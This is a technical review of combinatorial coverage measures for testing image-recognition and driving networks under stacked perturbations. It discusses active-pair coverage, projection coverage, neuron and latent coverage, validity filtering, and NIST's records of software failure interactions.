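*Simple t-way coverage* is the share of pairs of families (or triples, for $t=3$) for which all combinations occur. The four tests achieve this for two of the six pairs, or 33%. *(p,t)-completeness* is the share for which at least a fraction $p$ of the combinations occur. The four tests score 100% at $p=0.5$ and 83% at $p=0.75$. At $p=1$, it equals simple coverage. The same four tests therefore have a pairwise coverage of 33%, 79% or 100%, depending on the definition.

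Kuhn and colleagues also show that an array of strength $t$ with $v$ levels contains at least $1/v$ of the combinations of size $t+1$. The 25-row table for six families at five levels contains 20% of the triples, which is exactly this minimum.

### How tests of single perturbations score 75%

A test set can reach 75% total two-way coverage even if no two perturbations ever occur together. Three on/off families, night, rain and blur, give 12 pairs of settings. Four tests, one with no perturbation and one with each perturbation alone, contain nine of those pairs. The three missing pairs are night with rain, night with blur, and rain with blur.

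Software testers call this design *base choice*. They start from a default test and change one setting at a time. For any two families, the default test supplies the combination (0, 0), and each family supplies $v-1$ more when it is active alone. That makes $1 + 2(v-1)$ out of $v^2$. For combinations of $t$ families, Kuhn and colleagues derive

$$\frac{1 + t(v-1)}{v^t}$$

The number of families does not appear in the formula, so adding a family changes nothing.

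| Levels per family, counting level 0 | Two-way coverage | Three-way coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 36% | 10% |
| 6 | 31% | 7% |

The last row applies to ImageNet-C and the benchmarks modelled on it. If each family is either on or off, the clean images alone would score 25% on pairs, because a single test contains one of the four combinations for every pair.

Kuhn and colleagues see the 75% as favouring base choice. They cite a comparison on five programs with 128 planted faults, in which base choice used fewer tests than pairwise test sets and found as many faults, and they suggest that its fairly high coverage partly explains this result. Their view is reasonable for ordinary programs, where a setting's default value can contribute to a fault like any other value. In a perturbation family, however, level 0 means that the tester has not applied the perturbation. "Night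 3 with rain 0" is just night, so a tester learns nothing about co-occurrence from it.

Simple coverage also fails to show whether perturbations occur together. The four tests of single perturbations score 0% on it, but so does the opposite set, 111, 011, 101 and 110. In that set, every two perturbations occur together, and the only combination missing from each pair of families is the one with both off. Both sets also have 75% total coverage and the same completeness at every value of $p$. All of these measures treat the levels as interchangeable labels, so none of them can separate a test set full of co-occurring perturbations from one that has none.

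### Counting only active perturbations

The remedy is to count only those combinations in which every level is above 0. For two families at five levels, the 25 combinations consist of one with both families absent, eight with a single active perturbation, and 16 with two. Single-perturbation tests contain the first nine and miss the other 16. With $m = v-1$ non-zero levels per family, the stricter measure is

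$$A_t = \frac{\text{combinations of } t \text{ active perturbations that occur}}{\binom{k}{t}\,m^t}$$

Tests of single perturbations now score zero at strength 2, whatever the number of levels.

If a publication gives only the total two-way coverage $S$, a reader can still work out the worst case. The missing combinations might all be active pairs, so

$$A_2 \ge 1 - (1-S)\,\frac{v^2}{m^2}$$

A total coverage of 90% guarantees coverage of 84% of the active pairs when each family has five levels, but only 60% when each family is either off or on. The gap between total coverage and guaranteed active-pair coverage is therefore widest when conditions such as rain or darkness are recorded only as present or absent.

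The stricter measure has a loophole of its own. With on/off families, a single test that switches on everything contains every active pair, every active triple and so on, and scores 100% at every strength. Its total coverage for pairs is 25%. If the network fails that test, the tester has no idea which perturbations are responsible, because the set contains no night without rain and no rain without blur. It makes sense to publish both figures, and to add how many active pairs the tester ran in isolation. (Arif and colleagues run all the isolated pairs for the families they choose.)

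For six families at five levels, the figures for pairs are:

| Test set | Configurations | Total coverage | Active pairs | Active pairs in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 1 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean images and single perturbations | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 random configurations (expected) | 25 | 64% | 64% | 0.2% |
| 25-row covering array | 25 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Clean images, single perturbations and isolated pairs | 265 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

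Three of these sets cost the same 25 configurations, and their share of active pairs ranges from none to all.

### Weighted conditions and projections

None of these measures depends on how many images a tester has for a combination, so one image of a rainy night counts as much as a thousand. This suits ordinary software. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a NIST web page by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei with the same title as their report, states that testers can be confident the software works for the combinations in passing tests. A neural network's correct output on a single image does not justify the same confidence.

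Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposed a measure that takes numbers into account. Experts list the operating conditions, such as weather or the number of lanes, divide each into a few values, and give every value a whole-number weight for its importance. For each choice of $k$ conditions, a combination of values then requires as many images as the product of its weights. In this notation $k$ is the number of conditions in a combination, which the rest of the field calls $t$, and $n$ is the number of conditions overall. The coverage is

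$$\mathrm{cov}^k = \frac{\sum_{\Delta}\sum_{c} \min\big(n_\Delta(c),\, w_\Delta(c)\big)}{\sum_{\Delta}\sum_{c} w_\Delta(c)}, \qquad w_\Delta(c)=\prod_{i\in\Delta} W_i(c_i)$$

Here $\Delta$ runs over all sets of $k$ conditions, and $c$ runs over the possible combinations of their values. $W_i(c_i)$ is the weight of the value $c_i$, $w_\Delta(c)$ is the number of images required for the combination $c$, and $n_\Delta(c)$ is the number the dataset contains. Images beyond the required number do not increase coverage.

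Suppose there are only two conditions, and night has weight 3, rain weight 2, and day and dry weather weight 1 each. A rainy night then requires six images, a dry night three, a rainy day two and a dry day one, for a total of twelve. A dataset with 1,000 dry days, 40 dry nights, three rainy days and one rainy night has $1+3+2+1 = 7$ of the twelve required images, or 58%. By NIST's definition, its two-way coverage would be 100%.

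The weights can also express the stricter criterion for active perturbations. If level 0 has weight 0 and all other levels have weight 1, any combination that includes an absent perturbation has a product of zero and drops out of the sum. What remains is $A_t$. (This works only when the weights multiply. Cheng and colleagues also allow adding them or taking the largest.)

The "projection" consists of looking at $k$ conditions at a time and disregarding the others, and it keeps the number of required images manageable. To cover every full combination, the dataset must grow exponentially with the number of conditions. To cover every combination of $k$ conditions, it needs at most

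$$\binom{n}{k}\,v^k\,\beta^k$$

images, where $v$ is the number of values per condition and $\beta$ the largest weight. For 20 conditions with three values each and all weights equal to 1, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 combinations of two conditions and 30,780 of three. (Cheng and colleagues print 10,260 for the last figure, apparently by counting nine combinations per triple instead of 27.) The true requirement is far smaller, because each image belongs to one combination in every projection and so covers 190 of the 1,710 at once.

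### How hard it is to compute and to raise coverage

Without rules that exclude combinations, a program can compute projection coverage quickly by going through the list. With rules, the denominator must leave out combinations that cannot occur. For full combinations, this means counting all the configurations that satisfy the rules, a problem in the class #P, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. For projections, the program only has to check whether each small combination appears in at least one permitted configuration. Each check is a satisfiability problem, which can be hard in principle, but there are relatively few checks, so Cheng and colleagues place the computation in the lower class NP.

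Finding the fewest new scenes that complete the coverage is easy for single conditions, because the tester can keep adding scenes that use values that haven't yet appeared often enough. For triples, Cheng and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard just to decide whether one new scene can raise coverage by a given amount, even without any rules.

Their proof translates a standard logic puzzle into scenes. The puzzle is to set true/false variables so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause has three variables. For each clause, the proof adds to the existing scenes one that contains the only combination of those three variables' values that makes the clause false. A new scene that adds a new combination in every triple has to avoid all of those combinations, so it solves the puzzle. For pairs, they cite a survey of the field that describes the question as open.

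Their program uses an integer-programming solver to find the scene that adds the most coverage, and repeats this until coverage is complete. They tried it in the driving simulator Carla with six conditions: weather (three values), straight or curved road, one or two lanes, the lane the car is in, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming one. Although 72 scenes were permitted, the five initial images and the six the program added were enough to cover every possible pair of values. Cheng and colleagues report only the growth in coverage, not how a detector did on the new images, so the example shows that the method can complete coverage but not whether it finds failures.

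### Coverage of neurons and of latent features

"Combinatorial coverage" can also refer to combinations of neuron activations inside the network. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, presented DeepCT, a tool that treats each neuron as on if its output is above zero and off otherwise. Two-way coverage is then the share of on/off combinations among pairs of neurons in the same layer that the test images produce. The definitions match NIST's, with neurons in place of settings, but simple coverage is called "sparse" and total coverage is called "dense".

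Ma and colleagues tested two small networks that read handwritten digits. Random pixel changes left sparse coverage at about 1% to 2%. DeepCT, which uses a solver to find small pixel changes that produce a missing combination, raised it above 90% after three layers and found misreadings for all 50 seed images. Random changes had found none, but the comparison favors DeepCT because Ma and colleagues picked the 50 from images on which 10,000 random changes each had already failed to cause an error. The solver's search is also much more directed than random noise, so the experiment cannot show how much of the success is due to covering combinations.

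Whatever its value for finding errors, neuron coverage does not show whether a test set contains a rainy night, because no neuron stands for rain. A large set of dry daytime photographs may well produce most of the on/off pairs in a layer, and adding a rainy night may produce no new ones. Neuron coverage also depends on the network, so the same images can have a different neuron coverage after retraining, while their coverage of night and rain stays the same. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, lists the relation between this kind of structural coverage and the aims of testing among the field's open challenges.

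Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) cover combinations of learned features with a tool called CIT4DNN. It uses a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called *latent features*, and another turns such a list back into an image. CIT4DNN divides the range of each feature into intervals of equal probability, builds a covering array over the intervals, picks a point for each row and generates an image from it. A tester who wants rare images can restrict the points to a thin outer shell of the latent space. CIT4DNN then treats combinations of intervals that do not intersect the shell as infeasible and excludes them from the denominator.

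The method does not require anyone to list perturbation families in advance, so it may find combinations that no expert thought of. Dola and colleagues report, citing earlier work, that test sets with higher latent coverage varied more in features that people had defined.

The autoencoder's training determines what each latent feature represents. For a handwritten zero, a feature may resemble slant or stroke thickness. In driving scenes, one feature might combine brightness with road width. If the autoencoder was trained only on daytime photographs, CIT4DNN could reach 100% coverage without producing a single night scene. Arif and colleagues raise a related objection, that neither DeepCT nor CIT4DNN guarantees inputs that a person could interpret as meaningful perturbations. A tester who has to show that the tests included night with rain therefore needs coverage over named conditions.

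### Combinations that cannot occur

A problem specific to named conditions is that some combinations are impossible and do not belong in the denominator. The Carla example has 70 pairs of values, one of which is impossible because a car cannot drive in the second lane of a one-lane road. The eleven images contain the other 69. Coverage could never exceed 98.6% if the denominator included the impossible pair.

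Some pairs are impossible even though no single rule excludes them. Suppose one rule allows snow only in winter, and another excludes green leaves on trees in winter. Together, these rules exclude snow with green leaves. The program therefore has to check each combination against all the rules together.

Software can apply almost any combination of perturbations. For example, a filter can add rain to a picture with a cloudless sky. Testers therefore exclude combinations mostly by judging whether the original label is still correct and whether the image resembles anything a camera would record.

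### Combinations that destroy the label

Benchmark designers usually check the strength of one perturbation family at a time. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected 38 types of perturbation from the literature and examined each by hand. They kept 32 and dropped those that could change the correct driving command, such as mirror images and large rotations. They then increased the strength of each remaining perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, set the maximum just below that point, and divided the range into five equal steps.

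Calibrating each family separately is sensible for single perturbations, but it doesn't ensure that combinations are readable. Level 5 is defined as the highest strength at which a person can still read the scene, so level 5 fog combined with level 5 blur will often be unreadable. Repeating the inspection for pairs would also take a lot of work, because 32 families at five levels make 160 single conditions and 12,400 active pairs.

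Readability also differs between images. Fog and blur may hide a distant pedestrian and leave a nearby bus perfectly clear. Excluding a combination for all images throws away good tests, and including it for all images counts some unreadable ones as failures of the network. (Some pairwise experiments filter image by image instead.)

### Stacked filters and real weather

A readable image may still be a poor substitute for the real condition. At night, a wet road reflects headlights and street lamps in long bright streaks, and raindrops in front of the car light up in its beams. A program that darkens a daytime photograph and then draws rain on it produces neither effect, because it has no information about where the lamps are or how wet the road is. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that many of their single perturbations are not naturalistic. Stacking two of them adds a further flaw,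 because the result leaves out the interaction between the two conditions.

Real reflections may confuse a network that copes with the stacked filters, or the filters may cause failures by creating artefacts that no camera records. A coverage table that lists "night 3 with rain 2" as tested means only that the two filters were tested together. Applying the result to real rainy nights requires evidence from real recordings or from a simulator that models light. Excluding such pairs from the denominator would not help, because rainy nights do occur and the tester still has to cover them.

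### Image quality as a measure of validity

Arif and colleagues tried to measure validity. For each of their five tasks, they combined four families at six levels each, giving $6^4 = 1{,}296$ configurations, and measured the quality of the perturbed inputs in each configuration. For the four image tasks they used the *Kernel Inception Distance* (KID), which passes the perturbed and unmodified images through an existing image-recognition network and measures how far apart the two sets are. A larger value means the perturbed images look less like the originals. For the text task they used BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts.

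On one image task, they judged by eye that configurations with a KID up to about 0.06 generally looked valid. In one example, two versions of the same picture each had perturbation levels adding up to 10. The version with four active perturbations, at levels 1, 1, 3 and 5, had a KID of 0.043 and was probably valid. The version with only three had a KID of 0.088 and was probably invalid. KID could be low even when the levels added up to 14. A simple cap on the number of perturbations or on their total severity would therefore exclude valid tests and keep invalid ones.

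KID is also an imperfect guide. Arif and colleagues show images with equal scores, only some of which are identifiable. Near the boundary, images with a worse score were sometimes easier to recognise than images with a better one. Part of the reason may be that KID describes a whole collection, so a configuration has one value however much its images differ. It also measures resemblance to the clean images, not readability. Heavy rain makes a street look very different without hiding a stop sign, while a small smudge over the sign can hide it and hardly affect the statistics.

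They also predicted the quality of configurations with three or four active perturbations from those with fewer, using the same method as for robustness scores. The average error was near zero on three tasks and about 0.1 on the other two. With an error of 0.1, a cut-off as low as 0.06 would be of little use, and the tester would have to measure the quality rather than predict it. Measuring it is practical because it requires no labels.

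### Who sets the threshold

Arif and colleagues leave the cut-off to the user because it depends on the data, the perturbations and the application. TestifAI keeps severe configurations and shows their quality next to their robustness, so users can restrict a query to those above a chosen quality. This seems better than deleting them, because a camera sometimes delivers an unreadable picture and a car must then respond safely. The original label is the wrong standard for such pictures, but the developer still needs to know how the system behaves.

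International standards offer little help in choosing families, levels and exclusions. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), the technical report TR 29119-11 on testing AI-based systems, lists combinatorial testing first among its black-box methods, ahead of back-to-back, A/B, metamorphic and exploratory testing. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, objects that the report describes the method in a few sentences and does not explain what to do or whether the method suits image data. ISO/IEC's specification TS 42119-2 (2025) explains how to apply the general software-testing standards to AI systems and bases the choice of techniques on each system's risks.

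The people who choose which combinations to exclude are often those whose system is under test, and excluding any untested combination raises the coverage. In a small example from Cheng and colleagues, there are three conditions with three values each, and the data cover three of the 27 full combinations, or 11%. Adding one rule excludes six combinations, so the same data cover three of 21, or 14%.

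Declaring missing pairs invalid can raise coverage substantially without adding any images. Six families at five levels have 240 active pairs. If a test set contains 120 of them, its coverage is 50%. Declaring 60 of the missing pairs invalid raises this to 67%, and declaring all 120 invalid raises it to 100%. The average robustness score is likely to rise too, because the pairs that look invalid tend to be the severe ones, where networks do worst. To guard against this, a tester can fix the rules before seeing any results, publish the list of excluded pairs with reasons, and report coverage with and without them.

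### Invalid rows in a covering array

Excluding unreadable pairs can also make a covering array look more complete than it is. In the 25-row table, night 3 with fog 4 occurs only in row 302412. If this pair makes the images unreadable, a tester who only removes it from the list of pairs to cover still reports 100%, because every other pair occurs in some row. But the row's 14 other pairs occur in no other row, so they are not tested on any readable image. The valid rows contain 360 of the 374 remaining pairs, or 96%. If ten rows each contain one unreadable pair, valid coverage falls to 225 of 365, or 62%.

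The tester should therefore give the rules to the program that builds the array, which can place the allowed pairs in rows that satisfy the rules. This usually works for rules about pairs, but it does not catch rows whose images become unreadable because five mild perturbations add up. Because there are so few rows, a person can check for these by looking at a sample of images from each row before running the network.

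## Records of software failures and whether their lesson carries over

The strength a tester needs depends on how many settings must coincide to cause a real failure. According to Kuhn and colleagues, nobody had studied this for more than two settings when NIST began studying it in 1999.

NIST researchers read bug reports and counted how many conditions had to hold together before each failure appeared. If a microwave oven's control module fails when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) defined this number and used it to classify 329 error reports from a scientific data system that NASA was still developing. *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) had already done the same for the Mozilla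 web browser and the Apache web server. One browser bug, which left a window blank until the user typed a search term, counts as one condition because opening the window is enough to trigger it.

Kuhn and colleagues' NIST guide collects these results with three others. The table shows the cumulative percentage of failures, with the number of reports in brackets where the studies give one.

| Conditions | Medical devices (109) | Browser (194) | Server (171) | NASA database (329) | Network security | Collision avoidance |
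|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% | not reported |
| Up to 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% | 53% |
| Up to 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% | 74% |
| Up to 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| Up to 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column deserves less weight than the others. As NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* points out, researchers planted those errors, so the percentages partly reflect which errors they chose.

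Later data fit the pattern. Among 3,045 reported vulnerabilities that let an attacker take a service offline, 93% needed one condition to trigger them and none needed more than three. Tutorial slides from SBA Research (2019) show ten data sets, including several from the MySQL database and newer versions of Apache, with no failure that needed more than six conditions.

NIST calls this the *interaction rule*: most failures require one or two conditions, and progressively fewer require three or more. The rule gives limited support for pairwise testing, because pairwise tests would have missed 3% of the medical failures but 30% of the server failures and 38% of the network security failures. Results can differ as much within one program. Kuhn and Reilly cite tests of a spacecraft's planning software in which pairwise tests found 88% of the bugs in one class and 50% in another.

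NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering four-way to six-way combinations, which it calls "effectively exhaustive", with the qualification "within reason". When each perturbation has several severity levels, this coverage can require thousands of tests.

### What the records leave out

These statistics include a failure only if someone noticed it, reported it and worked out what triggered it. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, only 109 had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the failure. The browser sample consists of critical bugs that developers had verified and fixed, which excludes any they could not reproduce.

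This probably removes more of the complicated failures than the simple ones. Suppose each condition holds in one run out of ten, independently of the rest. Two given conditions then coincide in one run out of a hundred, and seven in one out of ten million. A seven-way failure could stay in a program for years without anyone seeing it twice. It would also do little harm because it is so rare, which is a fair defence of the rule for ordinary software. The defence is weaker for cameras, because night, rain and blur do not occur independently.

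The counts are also uncertain. The server reports often list the user's whole configuration, and perhaps only one or two of the settings mattered, so some failures counted as needing five or six conditions may have needed fewer. The browser reports can undercount the conditions, because they name the function that triggers a bug, and a function that counts as one condition may set several others. Kuhn and Reilly also note that the reports do not describe how much testing had taken place, so people may have been finding the easy bugs first.

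There is some sign of that. Slides on NASA's website compare the systems by their number of users:

| System | Users | Failures that need one condition |
|---|---|---|
| NASA database | tens of testers | 68% |
| Medical devices | hundreds | 66% |
| Server | tens of millions | 42% |
| Browser | tens of millions | 29% |
| Network security | hundreds of millions | 17% |

As more people use a program, fewer simple failures may remain to be found. Five systems that differ in many other ways are not enough to prove this, but if it is right, the distribution of failures depends on a program's history as well as its design. The same might be true of a neural network. If its developers train it on each perturbation separately until it handles each one alone, the remaining failures will be those that require several perturbations at once.

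### Why ordinary code fails on few conditions

Programs make decisions at branches, and most branches check only a few variables. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether the pressure is below 10 and, if so, whether the volume is above 300. If the faulty line is inside the second branch, one test that meets both conditions is enough to trigger the failure, whatever the values of the other variables.

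They also counted the variables in 7,685 branch conditions from the software of five airborne systems. About 74% of the conditions test a single variable, 94% test at most two, and 98% test at most three, though one tests 19. The failures in NASA's database, the system that only its testers had used, have almost the same distribution (68%, 93% and 98%).

In the other systems, failures generally need more conditions than a typical branch tests. Nesting explains part of this, since the pressure and volume checks each test one variable but together hide a two-way fault. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that testing and use also remove the simple faults first. Kacker and Kuhn (2016) modelled such a shift mathematically and compared the model with the data. In the conference slides *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023), the model starts from the branch counts, and its curves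 move towards the recorded failures as testing continues. Some agreement is fairly easy to get when the amount of testing is free to vary, but the mechanism is plausible.

Branches also justify testing only a few values of each variable. If the code checks whether the volume is above 300, then 301 and 900 lead to the same line, so testing one of them is enough. In their 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues equate covering all combinations of the right size with exhaustive testing only if a few discrete values can represent each variable and the outcome does not depend on complicated sequences of events.

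A neural network performs the same kind of arithmetic on every image, so no line of its code runs only for rainy night scenes. Its neurons do switch on and off, but each responds to a weighted sum of many inputs. A test result at blur strength 2 is not guaranteed to hold at strength 2.5. As rain gets heavier, the network typically gets a few more images wrong at each step, whereas a program with a faulty branch works up to a threshold and then fails.

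### A margin that several perturbations use up

An invented example shows why this could matter for the choice of coverage strength. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly, with the right answer outscoring the runner-up by a margin of 10 points. There are six perturbation families, and each removes 3 points at full intensity. Any three together leave a margin of 1, so the answer is still right, but any four take the margin to −2 and make the answer wrong. There are 15 ways to choose four families out of six, so this image has 15 smallest failing combinations, all four-way.

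A pairwise test set may or may not reveal this. Take the following six tests, with the digits in the order night, rain, blur, fog, noise, compression, and 1 for full strength:

110010, 110001, 101100, 011100, 001011, 000111

They contain all four on/off combinations of every two families. Each test has exactly three active perturbations, so the network passes all six.

The construction credited to Kleitman, Spencer and Katona also needs six tests for six perturbation families. One test is the clean image, and each family is active in three of the other five. That makes 18 activations over five tests, so at least one test must have four or more active perturbations, and the network fails it. This set reveals the failure only because it combines more perturbations in a single test.

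With several severity levels, the number of perturbations needed to cause a failure is no longer fixed. If each level removes 0.75 points, so that level 4 still removes 3, the network fails seven rows of the 25-row table for six families at five levels. In row 444440, any four of the five active perturbations are enough to cause the failure. Row 043214 fails only with all five, because dropping even the level-1 noise leaves a margin of 0.25. At level 2, all six families together remove only 9 points, so the network never fails.

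Images differ in their margins too. If the margins in a test set were spread evenly between 0 and 20, and each family again removed 3 points, then 15% of the images would fail with one perturbation, another 15% would need two, and so on up to six, which 10% would survive. The robustness score would fall steadily, from 85% with one active perturbation to 10% with six. Only a third of the failing images would fail with two perturbations or fewer, compared with 93% of the failures in NASA's database. But if most images had a margin below 3, single perturbations would cause most failures, and the curve would look much like those for software. The model is therefore a reason to doubt the rule but doesn't show that it is wrong, because the result depends on how real margins are distributed and how real perturbations combine.

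### The case for carrying the rule over

Advocates of combinatorial testing for neural networks argue mainly that the alternatives are weak. Kuhn points out in his slides that developers of safety-critical aviation software must show that their tests exercise the conditions and decisions in the code. Showing this means little for a network, because the code stays the same and only the weights vary. He concludes that testers should measure which input conditions they have covered. NIST (2022) makes the same case on its project page for autonomous systems, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) adds that the method can scale to large input spaces. In *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (2024), Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues claim only that ideas from combinatorial testing "can add confidence".

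This evidence supports counting combinations of inputs, but it doesn't show that two or three perturbations are usually enough to cause a failure. Kuhn supports that claim with two examples from road accidents. In one, a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, which he counts as two factors. In the other, sensors missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of the car's shifting angle in the rain and the direction of the sun, which he counts as three. These cases are hand-picked, and people who explain an accident tend to name a few salient causes even when others contributed. Kuhn's slides list as an open research question whether the range of one to six factors also holds for autonomous systems.

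In their paper on *TESTNAV*, a method that searches for damaging combinations of perturbations, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) credit Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) with showing that combined perturbations expose failures that separate tests miss. So interaction failures do occur in neural networks, but this finding doesn't establish how many perturbations they usually need.

Two other arguments for the rule are stronger. First, if a network's training set contains many night scenes and many rainy scenes but hardly any rainy nights, the network may fail on that pair. Such a gap would act much like a faulty branch in code. Second, self-driving cars also contain much conventional software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical system as a loop in which perception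 feeds a path planner and a controller. Where the planner and controller are ordinary code, the records of software failures apply directly to their faults.

A tester can use a covering array without believing the rule. In the invented example, the 25-row table found the four-way and five-way failures because its rows combine many perturbations. That is a good reason to run such a table, but a pass doesn't show that no larger combination would fail.

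### No count of failure orders for networks

Nobody seems to have published a table like the software one for neural networks, showing what share of failures need one perturbation, two, three and so on. Arif and colleagues, in their account of TestifAI, still describe the idea that most failures are low-order as an assumption of combinatorial testing.

TESTNAV comes fairly close. Arif, Hartung and colleagues ran all 1,296 configurations of four perturbation families at six levels each, on tasks that included image classification. They then selected the configurations that no other could beat on either damage done or closeness to the original inputs without doing worse on the other. For the image classifier, 27 configurations qualified under each of two measures of closeness, SSIM (which compares the structure of each image with its original) and KID.

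| Active perturbations | All configurations | Selected with SSIM | Selected with KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 150 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | 500 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 625 | 2 | 2 |

Configurations with one or two active perturbations appear far more often than expected from their number, which is mildly encouraging for pairwise testing. But both columns use the same network and images, and changing only the measure raises the count for three perturbations from 4 to 14. An active perturbation may also be unnecessary, since a single perturbation may cause nearly all the damage in a configuration with three.

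*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) makes it possible to count how many perturbations a failure requires, though only up to two. It gave four models 1,500 questions about images and altered the image, the wording of the question, or both. Qwen2.5-VL answered 1,072 of the unaltered questions correctly. The reported figures imply that 532 of these failed when either the image or the wording changed alone, another 155 failed only when both changed, and 385 passed every test. One perturbation was therefore enough for 77% of the 687 questions that failed, and the other 23% required two. Across the four models, the share that required two ranges from 16% to 26%.

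That looks rather like the software records, but the experiment never applied more than two perturbations at once, so it could not reveal failures that need three or more. Each question also had 400 tests with two perturbations and only 40 with one, which gave pairs more chances to cause a failure. It is unknown how many of the 385 surviving questions would fail if a third perturbation were added.

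A fuller count may not need many new experiments. Arif, Hartung and colleagues have already run every combination of their four families of perturbations on 10,000 images. If they kept the classifier's answers, a short program could find the smallest number of perturbations that makes the classifier fail on each image.

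## Experiments with pairwise sets of image transformations

DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues built in 2017, already combined image transformations two at a time, but it did not use a covering array to choose the pairs. It searched for pairs that raise *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test image. (DeepCT, described earlier, counts combinations of neurons instead.)

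DeepTest starts its search with a stack of seed images. It takes the top image, randomly picks two transformations and a strength for each, and applies both. If the result activates neurons that no earlier test activated, DeepTest keeps it as a test, puts it on top of the stack and adds the two transformations to a queue. The next attempt on the same image takes its first transformation from the queue and only the second at random, so DeepTest retries a successful transformation at a new strength and with a newly chosen second transformation. After a fixed number of failed attempts, DeepTest moves on to the image now on top of the stack. This image is often one DeepTest has just generated, so later tests may combine four or six transformations. The search ends when the stack is empty.

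Tian and colleagues tested a search for combinations of transformations on steering networks from a contest held by Udacity, an online school. In the image-processing part of one network, Chauffeur, 7,000 images with a single transformation each activated 75% of the neurons. The search activated 88% with 254 images made from the same 100 seed images. It tried more than 254 images, since that figure counts only the ones it kept.

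With a tolerance of five times the network's usual squared error, the search images produced 820 errors in three networks, 666 of them in one called Rambo. Tian and colleagues judged 46 of the 820 to be false alarms. Before counting errors under single transformations, they dropped any setting that changed the network's overall squared error by more than a small amount, because such a setting might have changed the correct steering angle. They did not filter the search images this way, so a large rotation alone could have caused some of the 820 errors, and the count does not show that a combination was necessary.

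### A pairwise set for each image

*A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by first testing each change alone. It uses ten settings for each of DeepTest's seven transformations: blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scaling, shear (slanting the picture sideways) and translation (shifting it). The experiment does not cover night or bad weather, because every brightness setting makes the picture lighter and no transformation adds rain or fog.

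The Udacity test set has 5,614 frames. Steering angles range from −1 to 1, representing 25 degrees in either direction. Chandrasekaran and colleagues divided this range into 20 groups of width 0.1, one of which was empty, and picked one frame at random from each of the other 19. They applied the 70 single changes to each frame and ran three networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo. A setting passed the filter if it moved every network's prediction by at most 0.1, or 2.5 degrees.

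In their worked example, a frame from a sharp turn, 33 settings passed for Autumn, 48 for Chauffeur and 57 for Rambo, but only 28 passed for all three. From these 28, the ACTS tool built a pairwise set of 121 tests. Across the 19 frames, between 16 and 50 settings passed, and the pairwise sets had between 33 and 126 tests, 2,046 in total. (Most of the sizes are multiples of 11, so ACTS probably treated "absent" as an eleventh level. If so, many tests combine fewer than seven changes.)

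### What the filter keeps and discards

The filter was meant to remove images whose correct steering angle had changed, but it measures changes in the networks' predictions. If a slight blur moves a prediction by 0.2, the network has probably failed, yet the filter discards the image as an invalid test. It also keeps images whose correct steering angle has changed if all three networks' predictions barely change.

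Only five settings failed for every frame: rotations of 24 and 27 degrees and shears of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The rotation of 30 degrees and each shear from 0.7 to 1.0 must therefore have passed for at least one frame. An image rotated by 30 degrees is no more valid than one rotated by 27, so the predictions were presumably close to the original ones by chance.

The pairwise tests were filtered to include only settings that had moved the prediction by 0.1 or less when applied alone, so any larger deviation must come from combining them. For one frame, 29 of the 121 tests gave inconsistent predictions with Autumn and 95 with Chauffeur. With a tolerance of 0.1, more than half of the tests were inconsistent for six frames with Autumn and for seven with Chauffeur. Rambo had few or no inconsistent tests for most frames, and with a tolerance of 0.2 it passed every test for 16 of the 19 frames.

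These are interaction failures in the sense testers use. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also see initial support for the hypothesis that a few transformations are enough to trigger such behaviour, but the experiment cannot show this, because a test may combine up to seven transformations and nobody determined which of them were responsible. Removing them one at a time would have taken at most seven more images per failing test.

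The failures could occur without an interaction effect. Three changes that each move the angle by 0.04 in the same direction add up to 0.12, which exceeds the tolerance even though the joint effect is exactly the sum of the single ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had measured each single deviation, so they could have compared the sums with the joint results.

Some deviations may also not be errors, because the reference is the network's own prediction for the clean frame. In the worked example, the recorded steering angle lies between −0.9 and −0.8, while Rambo predicts −0.62. If a combination of changes moved Rambo's prediction to −0.82, the test would count as inconsistent even though the prediction had become correct, while a combination that left it at −0.62 would pass. The filter checks each change only on its own, so it may let through a slight rotation, shear and shift that together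 alter the apparent direction of the road enough to justify a different angle.

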